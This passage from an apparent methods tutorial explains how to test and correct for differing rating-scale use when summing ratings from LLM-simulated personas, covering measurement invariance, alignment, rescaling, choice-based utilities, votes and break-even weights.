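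If she wants to sum raw ratings, which partial invariance doesn't correct, she should include only the questions whose loadings stayed equal.

### Why many personas make exact tests fail

Exact equality is sometimes a reasonable approximation with two groups, but the illustrative protocol has 40 personas and four questions, so its metric step adds 117 equality constraints. If each constraint independently had a 98% chance of being true, all 117 would be true only about 9% of the time. With a large enough sample, the test would detect even small exceptions.

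Comparisons between countries show the same problem. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, analysed answers to 17 civics questions from about 40,000 students in 28 groups (14 countries in each of two surveys). Requiring equal loadings across groups raised the chi-square by 2,084, and requiring equal thresholds raised it by another 19,350. Each step added 432 constraints, for which chance would rarely produce an increase above about 480. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *What to do when scalar invariance fails*, call scalar invariance an "unachievable ideal".

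Fit indices allow more misfit, and some methodologists relax the cutoffs further when there are many groups. Raudenská and Hanzlová cite a proposal to accept a fall in CFI of .02 at the metric step, twice the usual limit. But an index pools the misfit of all the groups, so one persona with a badly distorted scale could go unnoticed among 39 sound ones and might still determine a close decision.

### Allowing every parameter to differ a little

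Approximate invariance replaces "equal" with "nearly equal". In the Bayesian version, the researcher gives the difference between two groups' loadings a prior distribution with a mean of zero and a small variance v. If the data alone suggest a difference d with standard error s, the estimate for that loading is roughly

d·v / (v + s²)

With d = 0.3 and s = 0.1, a prior variance of .001 shrinks the difference to 0.03, one of .01 shrinks it to 0.15, and one of .05 leaves it at 0.25. The procedure has four steps:

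1. Standardize each question's ratings over all personas together. Standardizing within each persona would remove the differences in unit that the test is meant to examine.
2. Fit the model with a prior variance of zero, which is exact invariance.
3. Check the posterior predictive p-value, the share of data sets simulated from the model that fit worse than the real one. A value near .5 indicates good fit, and a value below .05 indicates poor fit.
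4. Raise the variance in small steps, for example to .001, .005 and .01, until the model fits and a further increase hardly helps.

The size of the variance v matters. Setting it to .01 means the researcher expects 95% of differences to lie within 0.2 of zero, which is a quarter of a typical standardized loading of 0.8. Van de Schoot and colleagues suggested that .05 was safe, but a later simulation study that Raudenská and Hanzlová cite found it too permissive.

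Approximate invariance suits many tiny differences better than a few substantial ones. When two of the four items had intercepts 0.2 apart, van de Schoot and colleagues found that it overestimated the difference in means by more than 20%, while partial invariance was almost unbiased. Researchers can combine the two methods. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* loosened the priors on the intercepts of three of the scale's five items, and the model then fitted adequately (p = .061).

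### The alignment method

Asparouhov and Muthén (2014), in *Multiple-Group Factor Analysis Alignment*, proposed another way to handle many groups, which doesn't require the researcher to pick anchors:

1. Fit the configural model, with the mean of η at 0 and its variance at 1 in every group. Call the resulting loadings λ⁰ and the intercepts τ⁰.
2. For any other mean α_g and variance ψ_g, calculate the loadings and intercepts that fit equally well: λ = λ⁰/√ψ_g and τ = τ⁰ − α_g·λ⁰/√ψ_g.
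3. Search for the means and variances that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across groups.

The third step adds up a penalty for each parameter in every pair of groups. The penalty is roughly the square root of the difference between the two groups, so one difference of 1 adds 1 to the total, while four differences of 0.25 add 2. The search therefore favours solutions in which most parameters nearly match and a few differ a lot.

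That preference helps if most questions are sound. Suppose the student's loadings are all 2 and the nurse's are 2, 3, 3 and 3, because her prompt makes the model exaggerate three of the four answers. Leaving her scale alone gives a loss of 3 from the loading differences. Treating her wants as 1.5 times as strong changes her loadings to 1.33, 2, 2 and 2 and reduces the loss to 0.82. Alignment would select the second solution, treat the exaggerated questions as sound and flag the only accurate one. Asparouhov and Muthén acknowledge that alignment fails this way when most items share the same bias. A persona prompt could easily produce such a bias because it affects every answer.

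In the civics data, 33% of the thresholds and 11% of the loadings still differed significantly after alignment, an average of 22%. Muthén and Asparouhov consider the results trustworthy below about 25% and recommend a simulation study above that. In a simulation by Marsh and colleagues, alignment recovered latent means more accurately than the scalar model and, especially, stepwise partial invariance. Asparouhov and Muthén co-authored that study, so it wasn't an independent evaluation.

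Sample size is the main obstacle to using alignment with simulated citizens. With 60 groups, alignment gave satisfactory results when each group had 1,000 respondents and no more than 20% of the parameters differed. If each persona is a group, its sample consists of the outcomes it rates, and the protocol had only 60 outcomes. *Investigating the Applicability of Alignment* also lists earlier simulations in which the standard version needed large samples. A researcher could more easily align demographic classes, each with many personas, but would then have to assume that personas within a class use the scale in the same way. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* applies alignment to groups of people defined by several characteristics at once.

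### What happened with well-being in 30 countries

Raudenská and Hanzlová applied partial and Bayesian approximate invariance to the same surveys. They analysed five well-being questions from 2011 and another five from 2017, with 30 countries each time and about 90,000 people in total.

For the 2011 questions, partial invariance required freeing two loadings and 44 of the 150 intercepts. Japan, Italy and Turkey dropped out of the comparison because three of each country's five intercepts had to be free. The 2017 questions failed even the configural step, so the researchers removed two of them. The remaining three still required four free loadings and 26 free intercepts, and Russia dropped out.

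Both sets of five questions failed the Bayesian test at every prior variance up to .05. Sets of three passed, at .005 for 2011 and .01 for 2017. The two questions removed for 2011 were about general happiness and health problems. The three that remained were about how often people had felt depressed, lost confidence or felt unable to overcome their problems. These three are more comparable, but they measure low mood rather than general well-being. Similarly, someone who dropped "how much would you give up?" from a set of intensity questions might end up comparing how upset personas sound.

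The two methods also ranked the countries differently. In 2011 they used different questions, which could explain part of the disagreement. In 2017 they used the same three questions, but Finland, India, Sweden and Lithuania each differed by nine places between the two rankings, and the two sets of results correlated at .84. Uncorrected raw averages correlated at .95 with the Bayesian results. Raudenská and Hanzlová still recommend latent means over raw averages, but a researcher who reports only one correction would hide how much the result depends on that choice.

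### Giving every persona the same range

A simpler remedy is to rescale each persona's ratings so that its lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

rescaled rating = (rating − persona's lowest) / (persona's highest − persona's lowest)

Dividing by the persona's standard deviation instead has much the same effect. Both methods completely remove a uniform stretch, but also any real difference in how much the personas care.

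Suppose a town can afford a flood wall, a stadium or a library. One persona's house floods every spring, and two others have little at stake.

| | Flood wall | Stadium | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona whose house floods | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Each of the two others | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Sum of ratings | 19 | 13 | 16 |
| Sum after rescaling | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The flood wall wins on the original ratings, but the stadium wins after either rescaling or standardizing. If the first persona's prompt had merely made the model exaggerate, the rescaled result would be the better one. Rescaling can't distinguish exaggeration from a real difference in intensity, because it sets everyone's stakes equal instead of measuring intensity.

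The meaning of "equal stakes" also depends on the list of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes include an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. If the three personas also rate that outcome, and all give it 0, the first persona's range becomes 9 and the others' become 6. The first persona then prefers the wall to the stadium by 0.89, and the others prefer the stadium by 0.17 each, so the wall wins again. The researcher is now assuming that the distance from global devastation to a favourite local project is the same for everyone, which may be more plausible than the original assumption but still doesn't come from the data.

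### Inferring utilities from choices

A researcher who distrusts the rating scale can ask each persona to choose between pairs of outcomes and fit utilities to the choices. This prevents personas from exaggerating with numbers, but it gives each persona its own unit. In a simple version of the Thurstonian model, persona i has utility u_i(x) for outcome x plus random noise with standard deviation σ_i, so that

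P(i chooses x over y) = Φ( (u_i(x) − u_i(y)) / (√2·σ_i) )

A persona's choices reveal only the ratio of its utilities to its noise, because doubling both leaves every choice probability unchanged. The software therefore fixes the noise at one value, so each persona's utilities are measured in units of its own inconsistency.

Suppose the student's preference for policy Y is stronger than the nurse's preference for policy X, but the nurse answers more consistently. The fitted gap is the fraction in the formula.

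| | True gap | Noise σ | How often the persona chooses its preferred policy | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, for X | 1 | 0.5 | 92% | 1.41 |
| Student, for Y | 1.5 | 1 | 86% | 1.06 |

Y should win by 0.5, but X wins by 0.35 on the fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues estimate a separate variance for each outcome, but this doesn't solve the problem. Multiplying all of a persona's means and standard deviations by the same number still changes nothing the researcher can observe.

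The sampling temperature has the same effect. When a model picks between "A" and "B", halving the temperature doubles the log odds of its choice, so every fitted gap between utilities roughly doubles. Mazeika and colleagues tested several temperatures and found that the fitted utilities correlated above .99. This shows that the relative sizes of the utilities were stable, but not that the unit was, because two sets of utilities correlate perfectly even if one is twice the other.

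If the nurse picks X ten times out of ten, the data put no upper limit on the strength of her preference, so her fitted gap depends on the software's settings. An indifferent persona can also look decisive. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often picked "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". The researcher should therefore ask every question in both orders and average the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did.

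Choices can still provide a common unit if every persona also compares the policies with a reference outcome, such as receiving $10,000. Dividing the gap between policies X and Y by the gap between receiving the money and receiving nothing cancels the persona's noise. The researcher must then assume that $10,000 matters equally to everyone, which is hard to believe when the profiles list household incomes. In graded forced choice, personas also say how much better one option is, which brings back a scale they may use differently.

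### Counting votes

Votes, like those in the simulated citizen assembly, can be used instead of ratings because they don't require a common unit. But votes don't record how strongly each persona cares, so a persona whose house floods has no more say over a flood wall than one who slightly prefers a stadium.

Some measurement problems remain. If the model adds a point to every rating of a kind-sounding policy, it can reverse the votes of personas who were nearly indifferent. Noise can also reverse votes. Suppose a persona's ratings average 6 for X and 5.5 for Y, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A vote based on one rating of each policy would go to Y about 24% of the time. Such a mistake moves a sum of ratings by about a point, but it changes the winner of a close vote. Averaging repeated ratings before counting the votes reduces this risk.

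### How different would the units have to be?

The researcher may not need to know the exact units. In the earlier example, A rated policies X and Y at 8 and 6, B at 4 and 5, and C at 6 and 5.5. X stays ahead until one of B's points counts as 2.5 of the others', which is B's break-even weight. For any persona j whose gap between X and Y is g_j, with g_j positive if it prefers X, the break-even weight is

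w_j = 1 − L / g_j

where L is X's lead in the unweighted sum.

| Persona | Gap g | Break-even weight | What would make Y win |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | A's points count less than a quarter as much as the others' |
| B | −1 | 2.5 | B's points count more than 2.5 times as much |
| C | 0.5 | −2 | No positive weight for C |

These weights change one persona at a time. To allow for errors in everyone's units, the researcher divides the total gap among X's supporters by the total gap among its opponents:

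r = 2.5 / 1 = 2.5

Ratings that fail a test can still be enough to show that an option X wins. If X's supporters gain more than r times as many rating points in total as its opponents lose, and no persona's point is worth more than r times another's, X must win. Its weighted gains exceed its weighted losses even if all its supporters exaggerate and all its opponents understate as much as that limit allows.

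How reassuring 2.5 is depends on how much the units could plausibly vary. The nurse's unit differed by a factor of 1.5 between the two choices of anchors, which is too little to change this result. But people's units varied by a factor of about four in Benjamin and colleagues' data. If personas' units varied as much, we could trust X's win only if the stretches were largely unrelated to which policy each persona prefers.

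For larger samples, the researcher should calculate the same weight for whole groups, because a difference between groups doesn't average out. In the earlier example, which had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, Democrats favored the carbon tax by an average of 2.5 points and Republicans favored the fuel subsidy by 2. The subsidy would overtake the tax if a Republican's point counted as more than 1.25 of a Democrat's. Few of the corrections in this section are precise enough to rule that out.

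A short report could accompany any sum of ratings:

- the winner, its lead and the ratio r against each rival
- the break-even weight for each demographic class that the prompts mention
- the range of units that different anchors, alignment or vignettes suggest
- the winner by votes and after rescaling each persona
- how often the winner changes when the researcher resamples the repeated answers

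If the rule compares levels, the report needs a break-even shift instead. Under maximin, Y wins in the three-person example, but X would win if B's ratings were more than 1.5 points too low.

A target utility covers many comparisons, and the researcher can calculate r for every pair of outcomes from the ratings she already has. She could then train the model on ratings only for pairs whose r exceeds the largest plausible difference in units, and leave the other pairs out or use votes for them.
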